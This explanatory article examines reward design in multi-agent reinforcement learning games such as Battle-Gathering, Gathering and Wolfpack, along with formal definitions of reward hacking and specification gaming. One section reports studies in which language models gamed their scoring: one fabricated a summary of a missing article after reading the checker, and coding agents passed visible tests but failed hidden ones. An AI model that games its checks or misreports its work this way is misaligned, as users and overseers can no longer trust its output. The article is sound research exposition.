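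Similar failures appear in tasks with more than one step. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small grid world where two agents do best at one location but lose 10 if either strays from it. Ordinary learners tend to settle at a safer location with a lower payoff. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) reports that a penalty of 0.5 for clashing choices sharply reduced the success of every baseline algorithm it tested. A method that made each agent's choice depend on the other agents' choices performed well, but it lost most of its performance when the experimenters removed that dependence. This is fairly direct evidence that difficulty coordinating caused the failures.

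MFQ could avoid part of this problem, because it can learn that attacking earns more reward when many neighbours attack. But their average action doesn't show whether they are attacking the same enemy, and sharing a target is what makes the attack quick and safe.

### Finding food first

At the start of training, agents act at random. An agent next to a piece of food has 21 actions, one of which hits the food. Two agents next to the same enemy have a 1 in 441 chance of both hitting it on the same step. The enemy may also walk away, and it recovers the damage from a hit within 20 steps. Food stays where it is, and none of the studies mentions it healing, so scattered hits by several agents can add up until the food is eaten.

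*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why early luck can have lasting effects. A neural network learns Q-values from a store of past experience, and it adjusts most to predict the values of the combinations of actions that appear there most often. If agents rarely try the best combination, the network may estimate its value badly and concentrate on the poorer combinations they try often. An agent that has learned to eat then spends more time eating and gets even less experience of attacking with teammates.

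In the 2023 study, the share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero during training. If the agents hadn't learned by then that a coordinated attack brought reward, they were unlikely to learn it later.

Rewards for hitting food can make its value even easier to discover. In the version of Gather used in *Decentralized Mean Field Games*, each hit on food earns 20 and the capture earns 60, so the first hit gives an agent an eighth of the total reward for that food. In the 2020 Battle-Gathering game, each hit earned only 0.5, so agents had to finish a meal to learn much about the value of food.

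Some evidence of this order comes from trained agents. Zheng and colleagues found that agents in the original gathering game learned to rush to the food first, and tried to kill each other only when they came close. But this is how the agents behaved after training, when food may have been the better choice. Without separate counts of meals and kills, nobody can tell whether the Battle-Gathering agents learned to eat or to kill first.

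### How self-play can settle into both teams eating

In plain Battle, a team that stops fighting earns nothing, so self-play continues to favor fighting. With food on the map, both teams can earn reward at the same time.

If agents find food a few times through random exploration, both teams learn to eat, since they are copies of the same learner. The more time they spend eating, the less they attack, which makes eating safer and raises its Q-value. The agents then have fewer fights to learn from. Total reward rises and levels off, so training appears to have worked. The team's weakness shows only when it meets an opponent that attacks, as in a face-off.

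This peace can last only if attacking an eater isn't worthwhile, or if the agents don't discover that it is. In the 2020 game, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues arranged the rewards in a cycle, so that in each pair of teams, either both earned 90 for killing the other's agents or one earned 100 and the other 80. At least one team could therefore gain by attacking a defenceless enemy right beside it. In the 2021 game, a kill earned only 5 points, so there was almost no such incentive.

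An accidental attack can also make peaceful agents aggressive. Tang and colleagues trained two agents in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. The agents first learned to hunt, sometimes together. Then one happened to attack the other and earned a large bonus. The agents became more aggressive and ended up staying apart and hunting alone. Whether agents in self-play settle into eating peacefully therefore depends partly on how often chance attacks happen and how much reward they bring.

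### Reward optimum or training trap?

A team may keep gathering because no other policy would earn more (a reward optimum), or because fighting would earn more but training never found a policy that does it (a training trap). Delay and the risk of dying can make gathering more rewarding even for a perfect learner, while poor exploration and credit assignment can keep an imperfect learner from finding a better policy. Coordination problems are harder to classify, because eating may be each agent's best choice while its teammates eat, even though the whole team would earn more by fighting. This is a training trap for the team, but retraining only one agent would not reveal it.

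Training maximises discounted reward, but the published scores are undiscounted totals for the whole match. A team that killed its rivals early and then had the food to itself might score higher over 500 steps than a team of gatherers, yet have a lower discounted return. If so, gathering would be the best policy for the objective the agents were trained on.

The reward settings make one explanation more likely than the other in each version of the game:

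- With the 2021 rewards, a defenceless enemy is worth only about 5 points, and an agent loses nearly 15 by putting off a meal for the five steps it takes to kill. Gathering is probably close to a reward optimum, unless enemies threaten the eaters. The recurrent teams that gathered well but fought badly did earn less than POMFQ, so they hadn't found the best policy. But since kills paid so little, most of what they missed was probably food.
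- With the 2020 rewards, the two choices are close enough that either explanation could be right.
- For 2023, the answer depends on the disputed value of a kill. If it was 5, the 2021 reasoning applies. If it was 200, with 5 for each hit, a defenceless enemy was worth about 185, and a team that ignored such enemies would probably be in a trap.

Even 200 points wouldn't always make fighting worthwhile. If a meal still earned 80 points, then for the agent that can start a meal every ten steps, an even duel followed by meals for the survivor would be worth about 152 points, compared with 168 for eating throughout. A team that avoided fair fights but attacked weakened or outnumbered enemies could be acting in the way that earns the most points.

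### Tests that would tell them apart

Four experiments could separate the two explanations. Each would need to record discounted return, meals and kills.

| Test | If gathering is the reward optimum | If the team is in a training trap |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer, with random exploration switched back on | Agents keep gathering and their return stays level | Some runs learn to fight and earn more |
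| Start from a policy that already fights well | Agents drift towards food and earn more as they do | Agents keep fighting and earn more than the gatherers |
| Train new teams against a fixed opponent | The teams with the highest return gather | The teams with the highest return fight |
| Lower the value of food, then restore it | Agents go back to gathering | Agents go on fighting and earn more than before |

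Longer training is the easiest test to run but the least conclusive. If agents no longer explore, a team stuck in a suboptimal strategy and a team that has found the best one will both carry on as before. A flat reward curve is also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which agents can't see everything and learning settles even though one of them could still gain by changing its policy. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how policies can repeatedly improve, get worse and recover during training, so the last policy isn't necessarily the best. Experimenters should therefore save and test policies from many stages, or they might mistake a temporary dip in fighting for a permanent preference for food.

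Researchers could avoid the problem of discovering a fighting policy by training a team in Multibattle, which has no food, and then continuing its training in Battle-Gathering. Tang and colleagues did something very similar in Monster-Hunt, a game on a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearest agent. An agent gets a reward of 2 for an apple. If both agents catch the monster together, each gets 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2.

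Standard training settled on a lower-reward strategy, and five alternative methods, including several designed to improve exploration, also earned clearly less than the new approach. That approach first trained agents under altered rewards. One example gave 5 for a joint catch, nothing for apples, and no penalty for meeting the monster alone. Some agents learned to wait together in a corner for the monster. With further training under the original rewards, they kept hunting together and got better at it, meeting up first and then going after the monster. They earned much more than the agents trained only on the original game, which had been stuck with a worse strategy.

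A policy learned under one set of rewards comes with value estimates for those rewards. Under different rewards, these estimates can be wrong, and wrong estimates can ruin a good policy as soon as training resumes. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues first retrained the value estimates while holding the policy fixed. Battle-Gathering teams trained with Q-learning would need a similar step, because their actions come directly from their Q-values.

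The result may also fall between the two predictions. In Agar.io, further training under the original rewards reduced joint hunts from 2.2 to 2.0 per game, while solitary hunting increased and reward rose from 3.8 to 4.3. A Battle-Gathering team might likewise fight at the start of a match and eat later, or attack only when several teammates are nearby.

In self-play the opponent keeps changing. Training against a fixed opponent avoids that, but whether the agent has good reason to eat or to hunt still depends on the opponent. Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent for Monster-Hunt and tested it with partners it hadn't met before. With a partner that tried to hunt with it, the agent averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples per game. With one that only ate apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples. At the game's reward values, that comes to about 110 points with the hunter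 and 36 with the apple eater.

A Battle-Gathering experiment would therefore need both a peaceful opponent and an aggressive one. It should retrain both single agents and whole teams, each from many starting points. If fighting benefited a whole team but not a single agent, the obstacle would be coordination.

Changing the value of food gives the most specific predictions. With the 2020 rewards, a meal would have to earn about 99 points to match attacking the most rewarding defenceless enemy, and about 78 to match attacking the least rewarding one. The risks of fighting would lower both figures. If agents come close to maximizing their reward, they should switch to fighting near the calculated value and switch back when food regains its old value. Changes in payoffs can have this kind of effect. In a similar food game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy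 Gradients* (2018), 225 agents gathered peacefully, but when there were 630, those far from the food attacked others.

If the agents keep fighting after food regains its old value, then the same rewards can support either fighting or gathering, depending on what the agents learned first. Whichever group earns lower returns against the same opponents, the fighters or the original gatherers, is stuck with the worse strategy.

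## When more reward means fewer wins, and whether this is specification gaming

A team can learn exactly what its reward encourages and still lose its matches, depending on how its total reward relates to the number of survivors.

### Return and the win condition

A team's return is the sum of its agents' returns. Leaving out discounting, it has three parts:

G = F + C − P

F is the reward for food, C is the reward for combat, and P is the total of all penalties. With the 2021 values, a team that eats M meals has F = 80M. If no enemy heals, a kill takes five hits. Each hit earns 0.2 points and the kill earns another 5, so a team that makes K kills has C = 6K.

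The win condition compares survivors. Two equal teams start level, and each loses one agent for every kill its rival makes, so Red beats Blue exactly when Red makes more kills. Meals play no part in this, but they can easily dominate the difference between the two returns:

G(Red) − G(Blue) = 80 × (Red's lead in meals) + 6 × (Red's lead in kills) − (Red's extra penalties)

With 25 agents a side, the kills term can't fall below −150. Penalties aside, Red therefore earns more than Blue if it eats at least two more meals, even when Blue kills every Red agent.

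Without food, only kills and penalties affect the return, so the team with more kills normally has the higher return and wins. This fits the results from plain Battle. But a game without food can have the same problem if it rewards something other than kills. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) uses small battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, and its stated goal is to win as often as possible. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. One of the designers, Mikayel Samvelyan, recounts in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing those units off.

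### A match in which the higher-paid team loses

Suppose Red and Blue each have ten agents on a map with 20 pieces of food. Each team either gathers or fights. The numbers of meals and kills are invented, but the rewards are the 2021 ones, without penalties.

- If both teams gather, each eats ten meals and nobody dies.
- If one gathers while the other fights, the gatherers eat 12 meals and lose six agents. The fighters eat nothing and lose nobody.
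- If both fight, each kills five agents and nobody eats.

| | Blue gathers | Blue fights |
|---|---|---|
| Red gathers | Red 800, Blue 800; survivors level at 10–10 | Red 960, Blue 36; Blue wins 10–4 |
| Red fights | Red 36, Blue 960; Red wins 10–4 | Red 30, Blue 30; survivors level at 5–5 |

Whatever Blue does, Red earns more reward by gathering (800 instead of 36, or 960 instead of 30) but gets a better match result by fighting, which turns a draw into a win or a loss into a draw. The same is true for Blue. Both teams will therefore gather if they maximise their returns, but fight if they care only about winning.

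The conflict between reward and winning depends on the size of the rewards. Under the literal reading of the 2023 rewards, each kill is worth 225 points in total. The fighters then earn 1,350 against gatherers, and 1,125 each when both teams fight. This makes fighting the better choice for both reward and winning, although the play in the example is the same.

At values in between, the losing team can earn more even though the reward favours the winning strategy. If each kill is worth 150 points in total, a fighting team earns 900 against gatherers, who earn 960 and lose. The reward still favours fighting for the winners, because they would have earned only 800 by gathering. Training responds to what a team could have earned by acting differently, and the rival's total has no effect on it. A table in which losers outscore winners, like the one from 2023, is therefore a reason to suspect the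 reward, but it doesn't establish that the reward favoured the losing strategy.

### What a tie-break changes

Two of the four matches in the example end in ties, which the studies score differently. In the four-team battle without food, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues count every team tied for the most survivors as a winner, so four teams that never fought would all win. Yang, Liu and Zhou break ties by reward in Multibattle but call a tie a draw in their predator game. They give no separate rule for Battle-Gathering.

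Suppose reward does break ties there. When neither team attacks, nobody dies and the team that gathers more always wins. For example, if Red eats 11 meals and Blue eats 9, Red wins by 880 points to 720.

This could mislead a researcher who checks win rates during self-play. Once both copies have stopped fighting, the team with more reward wins every match, so reward seems to predict winning perfectly. That no longer holds against an opponent that attacks, because one extra survivor then counts for more than any amount of food.

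Return is a weighted sum, so enough food can make up for any number of kills. The win condition compares kills first and uses food only to break ties. For the two to always agree on the winner, a single kill would have to earn more than all the food on the map, which in the example means more than 1,600 points.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of this kind of conflict. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

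J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. Usually one function is the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and the other is a proxy that the agent trains on.

The definition covers a single learner, so applying it to the example means treating the whole Red team as one learner and holding Blue's policy fixed, which makes Blue part of the environment. The true reward, given at the end of the match, is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The rewards are hackable whether Blue fights or gathers. If Blue fights, Red's switch from fighting to gathering raises its return from 30 to 960 and lowers its true reward from 0.5 to 0. If Blue gathers, the same switch raises Red's return from 36 to 800 and lowers its true reward from 1 to 0.5.

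Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it can never raise its score by switching to a set of rooms that the owner values less. But if it earns a point only for the attic, it scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although those two together are worth more to the owner.

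The definition is symmetrical, so the example also works in reverse. An owner who cares only about the attic and the bedroom loses nothing if the robot also earns a point for the kitchen, but one who cares only about the attic can lose out, because the robot scores more for the bedroom and kitchen together than for the attic. An irrelevant bonus is safe only while it is too small to outweigh anything relevant, which is not the case in Battle-Gathering, where two meals earn more reward than 25 kills.

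Hackable rewards are very common, though, and plain combat has one too. The win condition counts a team's own deaths as heavily as its kills, but the reward hardly counts those deaths. Against the same opponent, a reckless team might kill ten agents and lose twelve, earning about 60 points but losing the match, while a cautious team might kill eight and lose none, earning 48 points and winning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if agents may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. A small example suggests why. Suppose three policies have returns of 100, 80 and 0, and win 100%, 50% and 0% of their matches, so return and win rate rank them in the same order. A team that uses the best policy for 70% of its matches and the worst for the rest has an average return of 70 and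 wins 70% of the time, so it has a lower return than the middle policy but wins more often.

So almost any reward that isn't equivalent to winning is hackable, and the label doesn't help much in identifying which rewards cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. A training algorithm may never find the policies where more reward means fewer wins.

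### Why a reward can track winning and then stop

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to how designers choose rewards. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

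r = E[(R̃ − m̃)(R − m)] / (σ̃σ) > 0

Here R̃ is the proxy and R is the true reward, m̃ and m are their averages, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations, all measured under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Under this definition, a team that is rewarded for losing and then loses has not hacked its reward, because the reward was never a sensible stand-in for winning. Simpler definitions count this case as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

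One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, since traffic moves faster when the roads are clear. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. On the true measure, where numbers closer to zero are better, the base policy scored −2,280 and the speed-maximising one −57,380. In the other four settings the researchers tried, including a simulated pandemic and insulin control for simulated patients with diabetes, policies trained on the proxy without any safeguard also did worse than the base policy on the true measure.

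The correlation was real, but it described only situations that human drivers get into. People hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good, so the data contained almost nothing about how this affects journey times. Optimisation then led the cars into that situation because they could gain the most speed there.

The same thing could happen with food. Suppose three ordinary teams play an opponent that always kills four agents:

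| Team | Meals | Kills | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 332 | loses |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 504 | level |
| Strong | 8 | 6 | 676 | wins |
| Trained on reward alone | 12 | 0 | 960 | loses |

Among the ordinary teams, those with higher returns also get better results, because teams that move well and stay alive are better at both gathering and fighting. But nearly all the difference in their returns comes from meals. Training can raise the return further by producing a team that gives up fighting altogether, like the one in the last row. In the studies from 2020 and 2021, the algorithm with the most reward also won the most matches, but this does not rule out that the reward would fail in this way with more training or a different algorithm.

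Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation step by step, and on that measure the 2021 rewards look much worse. To calculate it, let the true reward be +1 for each kill and −1 for each death, which adds up to a team's final lead in survivors. Suppose that on any one step, an agent in the base team has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing a meal, a 1 in 500 chance of making a kill and a 1 in 500 chance of dying. Counting only the rewards for meals and kills gives these correlations:

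| Rewards | Correlation with the lead in survivors |
|---|---|
| 5 per kill, no food | 0.71 |
| 5 per kill, 80 per meal | 0.02 |
| 200 per kill, 80 per meal | 0.53 |

Even without food, the correlation isn't perfect, because the reward doesn't count deaths. Adding food at the 2021 values lowers it to 0.02. The reward is still a proxy under the definition, which requires only a positive correlation, but a designer who had calculated the correlation would have had little reason to expect the reward to produce winning teams.

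Whether any Battle-Gathering team hacked its reward in this sense also depends on the base policy, and no study specifies one. The 2023 MFQ teams reportedly lost to the other three algorithms, but they might have beaten a team that acted at random. A team trained in Multibattle, or a simple scripted team that attacks whatever is nearest, would be a harder base policy to beat.

### Is it specification gaming?

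Specification gaming is a broader and less formal idea. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. In one example, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead.

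The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the game's score, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher than human players did on average, and higher than it could have by finishing the course normally.

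The Battle-Gathering result is the same kind of failure only if four conditions hold: the losing teams earned high reward, they failed to achieve the intended outcome, that outcome was winning, and pursuing reward caused the failure. The CoastRunners boat clearly meets all four.

The 2023 MFQ teams had the highest average score of any algorithm, so they meet the condition on reward. They also lost, assuming the study didn't mix up its algorithms.

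It is harder to say what the designers intended. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues describe teams that compete for limited food in addition to killing one another, and the game deliberately rewards eating with 80 points. The food reward also differs from an ordinary shaped reward, which usually stands in for a sparse measure of success, as Booth, Knox and colleagues note. A reward for hitting enemies can do that because hits lead to kills and kills lead to wins. Eating doesn't lead to a win, except through a tie-break, so the food looks more like a second goal than a step towards the first.

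Krakovna and colleagues make a distinction that strengthens this objection. Researchers who use a game to test learning algorithms want to know whether the algorithms can maximise the reward, so a loophole is no problem for them, and finding one is even a good sign. A loophole becomes a problem when someone wants the intended outcome itself. The Battle-Gathering studies all tested algorithms, and nobody involved needed an army that could win.

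But in the 2023 study, at least, the final measure was winning rather than reward, since Yang, Liu and Zhou presented GAMFQ as the best algorithm despite its middling score. Where the rewards came from doesn't much distinguish this case from CoastRunners either. The makers of that game also placed the targets deliberately and meant players to hit them, but nobody wanted a boat that did nothing else.

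Another objection is that the agents were never instructed to win, because no reward depended on the result. That is also true of the boat, which got nothing for finishing, and of most other standard examples. Specification gaming is possible only when the reward doesn't fully capture the intended outcome. The objection does support Krakovna and colleagues' view that specification gaming comes from a badly specified task and not from a flaw in the learning algorithm, and it would be wrong to describe the food-gathering agents as cheating or disobeying.

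The weakest part of the case is the claim that pursuing food caused the defeats. OpenAI's researchers could watch the boat circling, but nobody has published counts of meals and kills for Battle-Gathering, and GAMFQ's winning teams must have gathered plenty of food too. Dharna and colleagues describe a closer match for the evidence, a 2021 contest in which agents played the dungeon game NetHack. Agents so rarely achieve the real goal, retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning with it, that they usually train on the game's score instead. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters. As with food, each rewarded action was legitimate, and the problem was what the agents neglected. But progress through a dungeon is easy to observe, whereas a Battle-Gathering team that loses may have neglected fighting or fought badly.

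### What else it could be

Several other kinds of failure can look similar from outside, and each would call for a different remedy.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it in training. In one well-known case, agents in a platform game earned their reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still went to the end of the level. The tie-break could produce a version of this in Battle-Gathering. Suppose agents received a reward only for winning, and both teams in self-play happened to be peaceful. The team with more food would win every time, so the agents would learn to gather, and they might keep gathering when they met an opponent that attacked. In the studies, however, agents earned reward directly for food in both training and face-offs.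 MFQ's scores against MFAC were its highest, so gathering was still earning plenty of reward while the team reportedly lost. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than goal misgeneralisation.

Reward tampering is easier to rule out. It means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Battle-Gathering agents can only move and attack, and they earn the food reward by collecting food, as the rules specify. There is also no sign that they exploited a bug in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues treat such exploits as a separate category of reward hacking because the remedy is to fix the environment rather than the reward.

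The most serious alternative to specification gaming is undertraining. An undertrained team does poorly on both its own reward and the win condition, as the recurrent teams of 2021 did when they gathered food well but earned less reward than POMFQ. The 2023 MFQ teams earned more reward than their rivals on average, but they may still have earned much less than was possible.

The length of a match gives a reason to suspect this. Even MFQ's best score amounts to only about seven meals per agent, at 80 points a meal. Eating them would take 70 of the match's 500 steps at ten steps a meal, or 210 at 30 steps a meal. If the teams did finish most of the food, and it didn't grow back, kills were almost the only way left to earn reward. Even at 5 points a kill, a team good at maximising its reward would usually have started fighting then. A team that ate everything and then wandered about until the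 end would have missed reward it could have earned, and the large reward for food wouldn't explain that. But an opponent that attacked from the start could have killed enough of the gatherers to decide the match before the food ran out.

The reward in the 2021 game is misspecified for anyone who wants winning teams, which follows from the arithmetic regardless of what the agents did. The 2023 MFQ teams could plausibly have gamed such a reward, but poor fighting could explain their defeats just as well, and the published results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

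### Language models that exploit their scoring

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured specification gaming in language models under much more controlled conditions. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unwanted. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users didn't intend it.

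In one setting, the model must complete several tasks, each described in its own file. A checking program, which the model can read, tests only that every answer exists and has roughly the right format. One of the files should contain an article to summarise but is empty. The honest response would be to leave the answer out or report the problem. In a transcript from the study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, the model writes code that must pass a set of tests, but one test requires a wrong answer, so only incorrect code can pass them all.

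All the frontier models tested gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rankings are out of date. To help identify the cause, the study also compared four open-weight models with versions of them that had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, the version with this training gamed the scoring more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because much of the training consisted of coding problems. Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability, since the original models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to game it.

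As in the food case, the language models scored high without achieving the outcome the score was supposed to indicate, and reinforcement learning made this more likely. But the food-gathering agents were still pursuing the reward they had trained on. The language models were no longer in training and were exploiting scoring rules they probably hadn't seen before, so they must have carried over from training a more general tendency, or a style of reasoning that leads to the same result.

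Language models can also understand instructions. When the researchers told them not to use the particular exploit in each setting, gaming became less frequent in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in a setting where models could log invalid sales to meet a quota, but the effect was small in the coding settings. A model that keeps gaming after such an instruction has been clearly told what its user wants. The agents in Battle-Gathering were never told, and they could only be given that information by changing the reward or the training.

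*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging in size from a data-reading program to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents can see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A hidden set checks whether the features work together, as they would have to in real use. The difference between the two pass rates measures reward hacking, much as one might compare a team's reward with its wins in a Battle-Gathering game. Every frontier agent passed nearly all of the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones.

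The visible tests are at least part of what the user wants, since a program can't work well if its features are broken. In Battle-Gathering, by contrast, eating food contributes to a win only when the sides have equal numbers of survivors. As with the defeats in that game, it's unclear whether the gap comes from specification gaming or a lack of ability. The gap was larger for smaller models, which may have been more inclined to write code just to satisfy the tests, or may have been worse at making the parts of a large program work together.

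## Games in which peaceful gathering is the good outcome

A Battle-Gathering team that collects food and ignores its rivals can lose the match. In several other games with almost the same moves, researchers hope agents will gather food side by side, and they count attacks as failures. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which all players could do well by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

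### What makes a game a social dilemma

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players each choose once, either to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe the game:

- R (reward) is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- P (punishment) is what each player gets if both defect.
- S (sucker) is what a player gets for cooperating while the other defects.
- T (temptation) is what a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates.

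Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if these payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S, so two cooperators earn more between them than a cooperator and a defector do. Otherwise the players could do just as well by taking turns to exploit each other.
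4. T > R or P > S. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the motive for defecting is greed. If P > S, a player facing a defector does better to defect too, and the motive is fear.

Three well-known games meet the conditions in different ways:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Motive for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | greed |
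| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | fear |

Attacking a rival in a grid game takes several moves, because an agent has to approach the rival, aim and hit it, often more than once. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies rather than to single moves. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, policies above the upper one count as defection, and those in between count as neither. The four payoffs are the expected returns from each pairing of cooperating and defecting policies. If these payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma from at least some starting positions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

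Battle-Gathering's win condition can't create a dilemma of this kind between two equal teams. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the two teams' scores always add up to 1. Equal teams therefore average 0.5 each whether they both gather or both fight, so mutual peace is no better for them than mutual war (R = P).

The rewards also need not give a team a reason to fight. In the invented ten-a-side match with the 2021 rewards, gathering counts as cooperation and fighting as defection. A team earns 800 if both teams gather (R), 30 if both fight (P), 960 if it gathers while the other fights (S) and 36 if it fights while the other gathers (T). A team that cares only about reward therefore has no motive to fight, either from greed, since T is below R, or from fear, since P is below S.

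### Gathering: conflict over scarce apples

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is "tagged", which removes it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging brings no direct reward to the attacker or penalty to the victim, so the only reason to do it is to eat the rival's share of the apples.

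An example with invented numbers shows why scarcity makes attacking worthwhile. Suppose one apple grows every four steps and two players share the apples equally. Over 25 steps, each player gets about three. A player that removes its rival for those 25 steps gets about six. If lining up the shots takes five steps, the attacker misses less than one apple, so the attack is worthwhile. But if apples grow faster than two players can pick them, the attacker gains nothing from its rival's absence and still loses the apples it could have picked while aiming.

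The trained agents behaved in line with this reasoning. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent Q-learning agents for 40 million steps in many versions of the game, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed away. They measured aggression by how often agents fired the beam while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

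Agents fought more when removals lasted longer. Leibo and colleagues describe the length of a removal as the cost of conflict, but it also determines how long the attacker has the apples to itself, so a longer removal makes an attack more rewarding for the attacker as well as more harmful to the victim.

### Estimating the payoffs

To check whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues estimated R, P, S and T from matches between trained agents:

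1. They trained agents in many versions of the game.
2. They labelled policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals as defectors.
3. They drew policies from the two groups and made them play each other in every combination: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
4. They averaged the rewards over repeated matches until the averages settled, which gave one value for each payoff.

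They repeated this for each setting of apple growth and removal time. Most versions that met the four conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A player that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none, so S is lower than P.

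These estimates depend on the policies that training happened to produce. A better learner might share the apples or attack more skilfully, which would change the payoffs. The method would still suit Battle-Gathering well. Researchers could train gatherers and fighters separately, play them against each other, and record the measured rewards in one table and the match results in another, both like the invented one.

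### Peace from short-sightedness or lack of skill

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' discount factor. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, attacked more in Gathering. An attack takes time now and brings extra apples only afterwards, so agents that give later rewards little weight have less reason to attack. When apples were very plentiful, even agents with a high discount factor stayed peaceful.

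Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is difficult, whereas an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player. Agents given more past experience to learn from attacked less, probably because the extra experience improves their dodging more than their aim.

In Wolfpack, the study's other game, network size had the opposite effect. Larger networks led to more cooperation because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close enough. Agents hunted together more when this bonus was larger and when the qualifying distance was greater. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending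 on the settings, the estimated payoffs matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

Battle-Gathering combines features of Gathering and Wolfpack. Agents can eat without help, as in Gathering, but must coordinate to fight well, as in Wolfpack. If the pattern from those games carries over, small networks and heavy discounting should both make Battle-Gathering teams more likely to collect food than fight. A simple test would be to train the same algorithm with several network sizes and discount factors and count the kills.

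### Larger populations and less food

Two MAgent games extend the question from two agents to hundreds. In Gather, Zheng and colleagues saw agents rush to the food and fight only at close range. This is roughly what we would expect from the results in Gathering, because a nearby rival is the easiest to hit and the most likely to eat the same food. They present the game as illustrating competition for limited resources, but don't say which outcome they prefer or report the number of kills.

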